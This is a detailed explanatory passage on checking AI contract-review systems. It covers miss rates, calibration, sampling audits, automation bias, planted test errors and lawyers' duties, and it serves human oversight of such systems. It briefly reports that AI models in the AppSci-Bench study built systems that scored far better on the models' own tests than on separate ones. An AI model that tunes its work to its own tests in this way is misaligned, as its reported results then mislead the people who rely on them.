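Some material items will pass every automatic check, so a company has to decide which items a person should read anyway and estimate how many material ones remain among those nobody reads.

### Accuracy when material items are rare

Suppose a company receives 10,000 contracts, amendments and vendor notices a year, of which 200 are material. Its system flags 90% of the material items and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

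| | Material | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| System marks it routine | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The system labels 9,490 items correctly, an accuracy of 94.9%. A program that marked everything routine would be 98% accurate but miss all 200 material items. The system's elusion, the share of items marked routine that are actually material, is about 0.2% (20 of 9,330).

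Precision and elusion, like accuracy, depend on the share of items that are material. On a test set with equal numbers of material and routine items, this system would have a precision of about 95%. On the company's own documents its precision is 27%, because there are far more routine items to trigger false alarms. If only 50 of next year's 10,000 items are material, precision will fall to about 8% and elusion to about 0.05%, even though the system still finds 90% of the material items. A lower elusion rate can therefore result from fewer material items rather than a better system.

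### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a person should read an item depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the item is material;
- *h*, the chance that the person catches the problem;
- *L*, the loss that the company avoids if someone catches it;
- *c*, the cost of the review.

Without a review, the company loses p × L on average. With one, it pays c and still loses p × (1 − h) × L, because the reviewer sometimes overlooks the problem. The review is worthwhile if

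c + p × (1 − h) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × h × L > c

Suppose a review costs $50, a missed problem costs $100,000 and reviewers catch 80% of problems. A review is then worth its cost if the item's chance of being material exceeds 50 / (0.8 × 100,000) = 0.0625%, or one in 1,600. An item that is 99% certain to be routine has a 1% chance of being material, which is 16 times that threshold, so a person should read it.

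On average, 0.21% of the 9,330 items marked routine are material, more than three times the rule's threshold. Reading them all would cost $466,500 and catch about 16 of the 20 misses, avoiding $1.6 million in losses. Under the rule, the company should therefore read them all unless it can identify items that are safer than average. If a miss costs only $10,000, the same reading would avoid $160,000 in losses, and the company should leave most of the items unread. Reading them all breaks even at a loss of about $29,000 per miss.

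The result depends heavily on L, which companies can usually only guess. Estimating L separately for each type of document helps, since a missed change to a liability cap can cost far more than a missed change to a billing address. L should include only losses that a review can still prevent. Once the deadline for objecting to a new subcontractor has passed, for example, reading the notice may achieve little. The formula also treats h as fixed, although reviewers may catch fewer problems as the number of harmless items grows.

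### Why confidence scores are unreliable at this level

To apply the rule, the company needs a value of p for each item. Many systems can produce a confidence score, so the company could let the system label the items it scores as safe and send the rest to a person. Researchers call this *selective classification*. They measure its *coverage*, the share of items that the system handles alone, and the error rate on those items. In the example, coverage is 93.3% and the error rate is the elusion, 0.21%.

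This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 1% of the items with a score of 1% turn out to be material. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers group answers by confidence, then average the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an error of 0.16 to 0.27 for confidence that four models stated in words, and 0.03 to 0.11 for statistically corrected scores. Even 0.03 means an average gap of three percentage points, 48 times the routing threshold of 0.0625%.

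The gap could be smaller for items that the system scores as very safe, but this is hard to verify. On average, only one in 1,600 items exactly at the threshold is material. A company would have to check thousands of items to tell whether a score of 0.06% should be 0.2%.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) measured how often models abstain when they should, using 5,314 questions from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites an earlier case and asks which of five statements describes what the earlier case decided. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none".

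| Model | Picked a statement when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

Like Jev, pplx-decider returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev was the most cautious model, but it also rejected correct statements about a quarter of the time. The text-writing models ran at low reasoning settings, and most are small and cheap, so stronger models may do better.

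Demir also trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 labelled questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.023, below Jev's 0.056, but the model still picked a statement in 38.1% of the cases where none was right. Good calibration lets a company choose a stricter cut-off, but it doesn't by itself prevent wrong answers.

Requiring two models to agree was more effective. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, the share of questions with a wrong citation fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each error is. If a wrong citation was ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person. In the contract example, a miss costs 2,000 times as much as a review. Demir's review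 rates don't apply directly to that example, because nearly a third of Demir's questions had no right answer, while only 2% of the company's items are material.

A cut-off that works for one group of documents can fail for another. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's raw confidence can become unreliable when the questions come from a new source. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, cites earlier research in which a single cut-off accepted English requests more often than requests in other languages. The study also found that recalibrating the scores for each language reduced the calibration error but did not increase the share of questions a model could answer at its English error rate. Recalibration changes the scores but generally keeps the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer that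 ranked above a right one still does. A German retailer should therefore test its cut-off separately on German and English contracts.

Some methods guarantee a maximum error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes one that uses labelled examples to calculate an upper limit on the error rate at each cut-off, then chooses the most permissive cut-off whose limit is within the target. For a target as low as 0.0625%, the company would again need thousands of labelled items, and the guarantee would apply to elusion, not recall.

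A score can still be useful for ranking. The company can have people read the riskiest items first and use samples to estimate how many material items remain further down the ranking. Systems that give only a few labels make this difficult. Cormack and Grossman found that the document-review tool aiR had just two usable cut-offs, one strict and one liberal, and "no principled way to choose between them". Contract tools that only mark clauses green, yellow or red have the same limitation.

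### Checking a sample of the routine items

If a lawyer checks a random sample of n routine items and finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on elusion is about 3 / n. If the true elusion is e, the chance that the sample contains no misses is approximately (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × e is about 3.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 medical article on the subject with the apt title *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

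If the lawyer checks 300 of the 9,330 routine items and finds no misses, elusion could still be about 1%, which would mean 93 misses. The system found 180 material items, so its recall could be as low as 180 / 273, or 66%. The example actually has 20 misses, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 52% of the time. The lawyer therefore can't tell from a clean sample whether the system finds 90% of the material items or two thirds.

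A larger sample helps less than one might expect because it is more likely to include a miss. If 880 checks found no misses, recall would be at least about 85%. But if the pile contained 20 misses, a sample of 880 would have an 86% chance of including at least one. Finding one raises the upper limit on the share of misses in the pile to about 4.7 / n, which reduces the lower bound on recall to about 78%.

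*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives a larger example. About 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and the system marks 491,500 as irrelevant. Reviewers check 1,500 of those and find ten relevant ones, an elusion of only 0.67%. But the estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as exact although it also comes from a sample.

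Ahmadia and colleagues also point out that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a sample containing 385 relevant documents. Lawyers often mistake this number for the total sample size. If 2% of items are material, a random sample would need about 19,000 items to contain that many, nearly twice what the company in the example receives in a year. Most companies will have to accept a wide margin of error or combine several years of data.

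The person who checks the sample should not know how the system labelled each item, because a "routine" label could influence the decision. The company can mix some flagged items into the sample so that the sample doesn't reveal the labels. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend re-examining any disagreements after the reviewer has seen the system's labels, and logging every decision that changes.

Before it sees the results, the company should also set the highest miss rate it will tolerate. *LLM4SCREENLIT* gives this advice for research reviews and adds that people should do the work if a system can't meet the limit and better instructions seem unlikely to help.

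### Sampling more where a miss costs more

A simple random sample consists mostly of items that matter little. Suppose 930 of the 9,330 routine items concern liability or personal data, and the other 8,400 concern less important matters. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 items from the first group. The table compares this sample with one made up of 200 items from the first group and 100 from the second. It shows the most misses each group could plausibly contain if the lawyer finds nothing wrong in the sample.

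| Group | Random sample | Possible misses | Weighted sample | Possible misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability or personal data (930) | 30 checked | 88 | 200 checked | 14 |
| Other matters (8,400) | 270 checked | 93 | 100 checked | 248 |

If a miss costs $100,000 in the first group and $1,000 in the second, adding the two limits gives a possible loss of about $8.9 million with the random sample and $1.6 million with the weighted one. The weighted sample is better even though it leaves more uncertainty about the total number of misses.

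To estimate that total, the company has to correct for the uneven sampling. Each miss in the first group's sample stands for 4.65 items (930 / 200), and each in the second group's stands for 84. Dividing the misses found by 300 would give the wrong elusion rate. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a simple random sample sufficient for most lawsuits, but weighting suits contract intake because a miss does much more harm in some documents than in others.

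The groups should be based on facts such as document type or contract value, not on the system's confidence. Otherwise, an item that the system mislabels with high confidence will end up in the group that gets the fewest checks.

### Testing again after a change

A measured miss rate applies only to the model, instructions and mix of documents used in the measurement. Ahmadia and colleagues advise considering a new validation when any of these changes substantially. A company that checks 25 routine items a month will have checked 300 in a calendar year. But if the vendor replaces the model at the end of September, only the 75 items checked from October to December are evidence about the current system. The company should require its vendor to announce model changes, and should store the model version with every label.

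For a quicker test, the company can keep a set of documents with known answers and run both versions on it. It should compare the results item by item, because many answers can change while the average stays the same, as Zhang and colleagues found. If a material item moves from "flagged" to "routine", someone should find out why before the company starts using the new version.

Such a test set contains only problems that somebody has already noticed, so it can't replace random sampling. It also becomes less informative once developers use it to improve the system. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had AI models build systems for seven business tasks, including compliance review and checking invoices against contracts. The models wrote their own tests, with a median of 7.5 examples, and 65% of the systems reached a near-perfect score on them. For systems built by Claude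 Opus 4.8 that still had room to improve, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests and 3.2 points on separate tests.

The same thing can happen when a lawyer adjusts a playbook prompt until it gives the right answers on ten familiar contracts. Whoever writes the prompt should not see the documents used for the final test.

### Lessons from electronic discovery

Litigation lawyers had this measurement problem long before language models. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied experienced lawyers using keyword searches on documents they knew well. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents but were finding about 20%. They could judge only the documents that the search returned.

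Grossman and Cormack (2011) challenged the assumption that lawyers who read every document set the standard. They presented evidence that software-assisted review could produce better results while people read only a small fraction of the collection. The evidence came from searches of 569,034 emails, of which only 0.3% to 1.5% were relevant, depending on the topic. Precision ranged from 67.3% (with 86.5% recall) to 88.4% (with 69.2% recall). A system can therefore avoid low precision even when material items are rare, but only if it wrongly flags well under 1% of the routine items.

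Results for language models depend on how researchers measure them. The table shows two document-review studies from 2026, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| Review | Recall | Basis of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| aiR on opioid documents | 87.7% (78% to 94%) | Expert's blind review of 1,000 documents from the whole collection |
| Older classifier and contract lawyers, same documents | 64.4% (52% to 75%) | Same sample |
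| Older classifier and contract lawyers, their own check | 100% | Sample of documents that the classifier had set aside |
| GPT-5.4 on research abstracts | 82% to 83% | 316 eligible studies that screeners had already found |
| Gemini 3.1 on research abstracts | 83.9% | Same studies |

The last two rows come from *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026). Two human screening processes had about the same recall as GPT-5.4. True recall could be lower, because nobody checked the studies that the screeners rejected. The researchers consider language models better suited to supervised use than to excluding documents on their own.

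The first three rows come from the Redgrave comparison. *Results Are In* reports an elusion of only 3% for the older process, although that process missed more than a third of the relevant documents. Keeling led the study and wrote about it on the website of Relativity, which sells aiR.

The 100% result is the most useful warning for contract review. A sample of the documents that the older process's classifier had set aside contained no relevant ones. But contract lawyers had wrongly rejected relevant documents that the classifier did show them, according to a passage from the Redgrave study quoted by ACEDS. The sample couldn't detect those errors because it was drawn only from the documents the classifier had set aside.

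The same can happen in the company with 10,000 items. If its reviewers catch 80% of the problems in the 180 material items that the system flags, they wrongly dismiss 36. The whole process then catches 144 of the 200 material items, or 72%. A sample of the 9,330 routine items would not include the 36 that reviewers dismissed, so the company also has to sample the flagged items that its reviewers dismissed.

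After seeing aiR's reasons, the expert in the Redgrave study changed ten decisions from "not relevant" to "relevant". Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that the original blind review had therefore missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents. Cameron also notes that nobody tested whether the expert would have changed decisions in the other direction, and that aiR's reasons may have persuaded the expert without being correct.

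Courts have disagreed about how much checking to require. ACEDS reports that in April 2025 a judge in litigation over insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to check only the discarded documents, and ordered samples from the whole collection. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, has advised plaintiffs in that litigation. He cites a 2024 comparison in which checking only the discarded documents overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five cases.

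In July 2026, another judge refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for its use of aiR. The plaintiffs had cited only the number of documents, about 204,000, and no specific failure, according to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026). The court applied the same standards as for older review methods.

An opponent in a lawsuit can sometimes show that a particular email is missing. In contract review, the other party may benefit from what the review missed and has little reason to mention it, so the company has to check samples itself.

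### Misses in systems already in use

Companies have little reason to publish contracts that their software wrongly approved, and may not know about them. The better-documented failures involve related systems.

Coinbase Europe, a cryptocurrency company, has to check customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that configuration faults left more than 30 million transactions, worth over €176 billion, without proper monitoring over 12 months. Rechecking them took almost three years and led the company to report 2,708 suspicious transactions. The Central Bank of Ireland announced a fine of about €21.5 million (*The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited*).

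According to the law firm Matheson (2025), Coinbase Europe failed to tell its regulator, the central bank, about the problem in May 2023, and the bank received notice only in November. The bank opened an enforcement investigation in August 2024.

At most about one in 11,000 of the affected transactions (0.009%) led to a report. A random sample of 300 would have contained no such transaction 97% of the time, and the company would have had to check about 33,000 to be 95% sure of finding one. Comparing the number of transactions received with the number each monitoring rule processed might have revealed the fault much sooner. A contract review system needs the same kind of count, because a random sample is unlikely to reveal a rare but serious failure.

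In another example, an engineer built an AI tool in 2025 for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, according to ProPublica, and the tool's instructions didn't define important terms such as "core medical/benefits". The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, according to ProPublica's investigation as republished by Truthout.

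These errors became public because reporters obtained the code, according to the journalism network GIJN. The tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, acknowledged errors but said department staff had later corrected them. The department told ProPublica that employees review each decision several times before cancelling or shrinking a contract.

A later reviewer can notice inflated values and wrongly flagged contracts. But if a contract review system cut off documents at the same point, the model would never receive a liability clause on page 30 and might mark the contract as routine. A lawyer who checked a sample could find the error only by reading the original file instead of the text given to the model.

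## How well people catch the system's errors

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices the system's errors. Lawyers miss a fair amount even without AI, and checking a machine's answer can make them miss more.

### What lawyers miss without AI

In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) tested junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and language models on ten procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. All three groups checked the contracts against a playbook, and the majority view of a group of senior lawyers counted as correct.

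| Reviewer | Issues found (recall) | Reported issues that were right (precision) | Time per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 84.5% | 87.6% | 56 minutes |
| Outsourced reviewers | 82.3% | 93.3% | 201 minutes |
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 91.0% | 83.5% | 5 minutes |

In a study by Onit, human reviewers missed about one issue in six. The junior lawyers' recall fell to 54.2% when they also had to point to the deciding passage. The senior lawyers agreed with one another less than the junior lawyers did, so some of the misses may be differences of opinion. The sample is tiny, Onit is a legal software company, and the models are long out of date, but the human figures are still useful.

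Two other vendors have published evidence on human errors. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Spellbook found drafting issues in 60% of more than 3,000 agreements that public companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Many were minor, but Spellbook described 2.5% as high-risk, mostly in provisions on payment, liability and disputes. Spellbook sells software that looks for such errors, and the total depends on what it counts as an error. *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) reports that Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, compared its tool with human lawyers on more than 4,000 data points from contracts. The lawyers' mistakes were mostly one-off slips, such as swapping the buyer and the seller. The models' mistakes were more predictable, such as making assumptions about documents that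 the contract mentioned but the models had not been given.

Electronic discovery provides larger tests. In one, a company tried and failed to choose a review provider by having seven teams of lawyers judge the same 28,209 documents, with each email and its attachments treated as a group. The share a team considered relevant ranged from 23% to 54% (Barnett and Godjevac, *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*). At least one team marked 7,960 groups as relevant, but all seven did so for only 1,063 of them, or 13%.

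When a senior lawyer overrules a first reviewer, the first reviewer usually seems to have made a plain mistake. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, examined documents from a 2009 research exercise on which this had happened. They considered the senior lawyer clearly right about nearly 90% of them and found only about 5% arguable. One first reviewer had marked an email containing the words "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" as irrelevant to a request about destroying documents. The published counts imply that first reviewers missed about 22% of the documents finally judged relevant (1,100 of 4,934), although the sample contained an unusual number of disputed documents. Senior lawyers make mistakes too. Grossman, who had been one of them, judged ten of the hardest documents again without seeing her earlier decisions, and she reversed three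 and called two arguable.

Lack of time probably adds to these errors. Staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt-collection case in which the defendant never responded, and have to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students rechecked 188 cases that the court had decided in the debt collector's favour, spending 14 minutes on each. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

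### Checking an answer instead of reading the document

A lawyer looking for the notice period in a payroll contract has to read through the clauses and may notice other problems. If the system reports "30 days, clause 7", the lawyer can confirm the answer by reading one line. This saves time, but the lawyer no longer sees the rest of the contract.

People also tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which researchers call *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, a lawyer might file a vendor notice without spotting the problem in it because the system highlighted nothing.

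The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had a more favourable attitude toward AI or if correcting them took extra effort. A review tool creates the same effort problem when approving an item takes one click but escalating it requires a written form. Companies can avoid this by making both choices equally easy.

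Readers who rely on a summary can miss the passage that matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. Students randomly received a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither. Highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. The summary made no difference, and the two together helped less than highlighting alone.

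Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two lawyers had judged good enough to publish, so the experiment doesn't show how students would have handled a bad summary. Even an accurate summary can leave out what a reviewer needs. "The vendor adds a support provider and updates its notice terms" correctly describes the payroll vendor's email, but leaves out India and the cut from 30 days to 10.

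### When errors are rare

The better a system is, the fewer errors its reviewers see, and people often miss things they rarely encounter. Psychologists have studied this by having people search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Targets appear in about half the pictures in a typical experiment, and researchers then make them rarer.

| Share of pictures with a target | Targets missed | Reported by |
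|---|---|---|
| About 50% | About 10% | Caruso and colleagues |
| Low (mostly 2% to 5%) | 30% to 40% in some experiments | Caruso and colleagues |
| 10% or less, untrained searchers | Up to 40% or more | *Individual differences* |
| 1%, simulated baggage | Four times as many as at 50% | Chen and Howe |

The figures come from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). Each paper describes results from several earlier experiments, so the rows aren't on a single scale.

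Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people could tell them apart from other objects about as well as when targets were common, but were much more reluctant to report one. The effect was not significantly smaller for professional screeners and radiologists than for novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may exaggerate the average. Searchers also examine fewer objects when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

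It is uncertain how well these results apply to contracts, because reading a clause is different from scanning a picture. The effect is also stronger when people learn after each picture whether they were right, because most of the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Contract reviewers seldom find out what they missed, so they might be less affected than the searchers in many experiments. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as examples of it become rarer, so a lawyer who hardly ever sees a material change might start flagging trivial ones.

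The problem is most likely to arise when a lawyer checks a sample of routine items. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 items a year, about one in four flagged items is material, but only about one in 470 items marked routine is. The limit of 3 / n for a clean sample holds only if the lawyer notices every miss in the sample. If the lawyer notices only 60%, the limit rises to 5 / n. After a clean sample of 300, there could then be up to 155 misses among the routine items, instead of 93.

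### Trials of people using legal AI

The most relevant trial is the second part of the Los Angeles study. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 debt-collection cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the evaluations came from students who worked alone, and the other half came from students who used an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant judged whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the supporting passages from the file.

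Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, and students needed 26% less time per requirement. The published recall rates also show how many defects the students found:

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
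| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

Recall rose from 75% to 84%, but six of the eight additional defects found concerned a single requirement. Most of the gain in accuracy came from reducing false alarms by almost half. The students were new to this work, so experienced court staff might benefit less.

The trial modestly supports the idea that people and AI together do better than either alone. Across the seven requirements tested, accuracy averaged about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Harvey makes a stronger claim that, according to de la Roche, lawyers with its tool regularly scored at least 5% higher than either the lawyers or the model alone. But Harvey itself decided which answers were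 correct when its tool and the lawyers disagreed.

Human review can also reduce accuracy. The assistant alone was right about whether the request matched the complaint 93% of the time, compared with 91% for students who used it. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly.

AI can make a person's good work worse too. In a 2026 trial with about 100 law students, those who used AI to summarise unfamiliar legal sources did 50% to 70% better than those who didn't, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. But when all the students later revised a legal memo with AI, some of the stronger memos got worse. They had only 20 minutes for the revision, and the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight time limits, according to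 Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*

Other trials tested how well people produce legal work with AI, not how well they find errors in such work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools, a reasoning model and a legal research tool, with 127 students. Both substantially improved quality in four of six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). None of these trials measured how often practising lawyers notice that a contract marked "routine" is material.

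### Documents that reviewers never see

In the Los Angeles trial, students had to decide on every requirement, including those that the assistant considered satisfied. They could therefore catch defects that the assistant had missed. Many contract systems send a person only the flagged items, which removes this possibility:

recall of the whole process = system's recall × share of flagged problems that the reviewer confirms

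If the system flags 90% of material items, reviewers who check only what it flags can catch at most 90%. More careful review can reduce the number of flagged items they wrongly dismiss, but to find the other 10%, someone has to open documents that the system marked routine.

Telling people to review AI output carefully doesn't solve this problem. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the New York courts' rules on AI and argues that the legal system substitutes process for evidence. A company can make the same mistake if it records that a lawyer reviewed every flagged item but never measures what the lawyer and the system missed.

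People may be especially useful for noticing missing content. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI comments on files that contain instructions for AI agents. It found that 24.6% of the human comments were about missing content, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments. In a separate test, three AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. These files are not contracts, but the results are a reason to have people read some unflagged contracts in full instead of only checking the system's answers.

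### Changing what the reviewer sees and does

Putting the source text next to the answer is the best-supported change to the display. Both the Los Angeles assistant and the highlighting in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment did this, and both saved time without an overall loss of quality. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. That is true of a quoted notice period but not of the answer "no such clause".

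Asking the AI for its reasons is riskier. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A fluent argument that a clause is harmless may persuade a reviewer not to read the clause. Companies could instead ask reviewers to write down a reason for each approval, but these studies didn't test that.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, having reviewers decide before they see the AI's label also reduces over-reliance. But it removes much of the time saving, because the reviewer has to read the document first. A company could therefore use it for sample checks and for its most important contracts. Just making people wait is less promising. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that a forced delay before answering did not eliminate the extra misses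 for rare targets in visual-search experiments.

Rotating reviewers might reduce boredom, but the search studies don't test it. A new reviewer would face the same rare errors, and Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that expertise does little to prevent misses. Adding a second reader doesn't reliably help either. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it didn't. One reason it can fail, according to Chen and Howe, is that two searchers tend to miss the same targets.

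### Planting errors, as airports do

Airports test how well screeners spot very rare threats with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot the threat immediately learn that it was a test. Becker and colleagues explain that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the system, although some of its images look unrealistic.

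Planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a real target in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback to every 250 real ones raised the share of real targets that students found, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. It made no significant difference whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered among the others.

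The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both T and O, how much they improved at finding each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Chen and Howe cite a similar result in which frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns. A company that plants only changes to liability caps may do little to help reviewers notice a new data location.

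Chen and Howe were less successful with planted targets in their own experiments, which imitated breast screening and compared planted targets with having two people check each image. With planted targets, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe therefore didn't recommend a clinical trial. In contract review, flagging more items can still be worthwhile because a miss can cost much more than a review (2,000 times as much in the earlier example).

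A company can test the whole process, from text capture to the reviewer's decision, by planting an altered document at intake. It can also give a reviewer a material item labeled "routine" to test whether the reviewer relies too much on the label. The second test also provides an estimate of *h*, the chance that a person catches a problem, which the company needs to decide which reviews are worth their cost.

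Contracts are harder to alter convincingly than X-ray images. If the company deletes an audit clause but leaves three references to it elsewhere, a reviewer may notice the broken references instead of the missing clause. A lawyer should also confirm that the altered document is material. The company must keep a list of the planted items and remove them before anyone signs one, replies to the vendor or adds the false terms to the contract database.

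How many errors to plant depends on their purpose. Planting 20 gives only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 16, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Making errors seem common takes more planted errors. A sample of 300 routine items from the company in the example would contain fewer than one real miss on average, so the company would have to add about 100 planted items to bring the share of material items to 25%, roughly the level in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

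Reviewers should learn the result of each planted test soon afterwards, but they don't need confirmation of every correct "routine" decision, which can make people more reluctant to report rare problems. Encountering errors may also make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had repeatedly encountered citations invented by AI rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. These are self-ratings, though, and more careful students may find more false citations.

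The German retailer could test its reviewers with a harmless notice from another vendor. A lawyer would add a sentence that lets a support team in Brazil open employee records, and the system would present the notice to a reviewer as routine. If the reviewer approved it, the lawyer would show them the sentence the same day and take the notice out of the queue.

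## Which decisions should stay with people

A company that uses AI to sort contracts has to decide which documents a person will always read and which the system can approve by itself. Lawyers' professional rules and data protection law limit this choice but leave most of it to the company.

### What lawyers' rules require

In the United States, the usual reference is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024. It is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand what the AI tools they use can and can't do, and managers should set clear policies on their use. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* cites it for the principle that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used AI.

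Opinion 512 doesn't require lawyers to recheck everything. In one example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller set of contracts and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read all the others. The example doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be. As the sampling calculations showed, the miss rate can still be about 1% even when a test of 300 documents finds no misses.

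Solicitors in England and Wales have a similar duty. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct holds those who supervise others accountable for the work done through them and requires them to supervise it effectively. This rule is about supervising people, but it is hard to see why a solicitor who uses software to sort contracts would be less accountable than one who gives the job to a paralegal.

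Some American states are now amending their rules of professional conduct for lawyers to address AI. Colorado was the first, in January 2026. Under a new comment to its rules, relying on technology doesn't reduce a lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgment, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026).

California has gone further with Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". An attorney must also personally verify every citation in a court filing, but only has to take "reasonable steps" to verify other AI output, which would include a "routine" label on a vendor notice.

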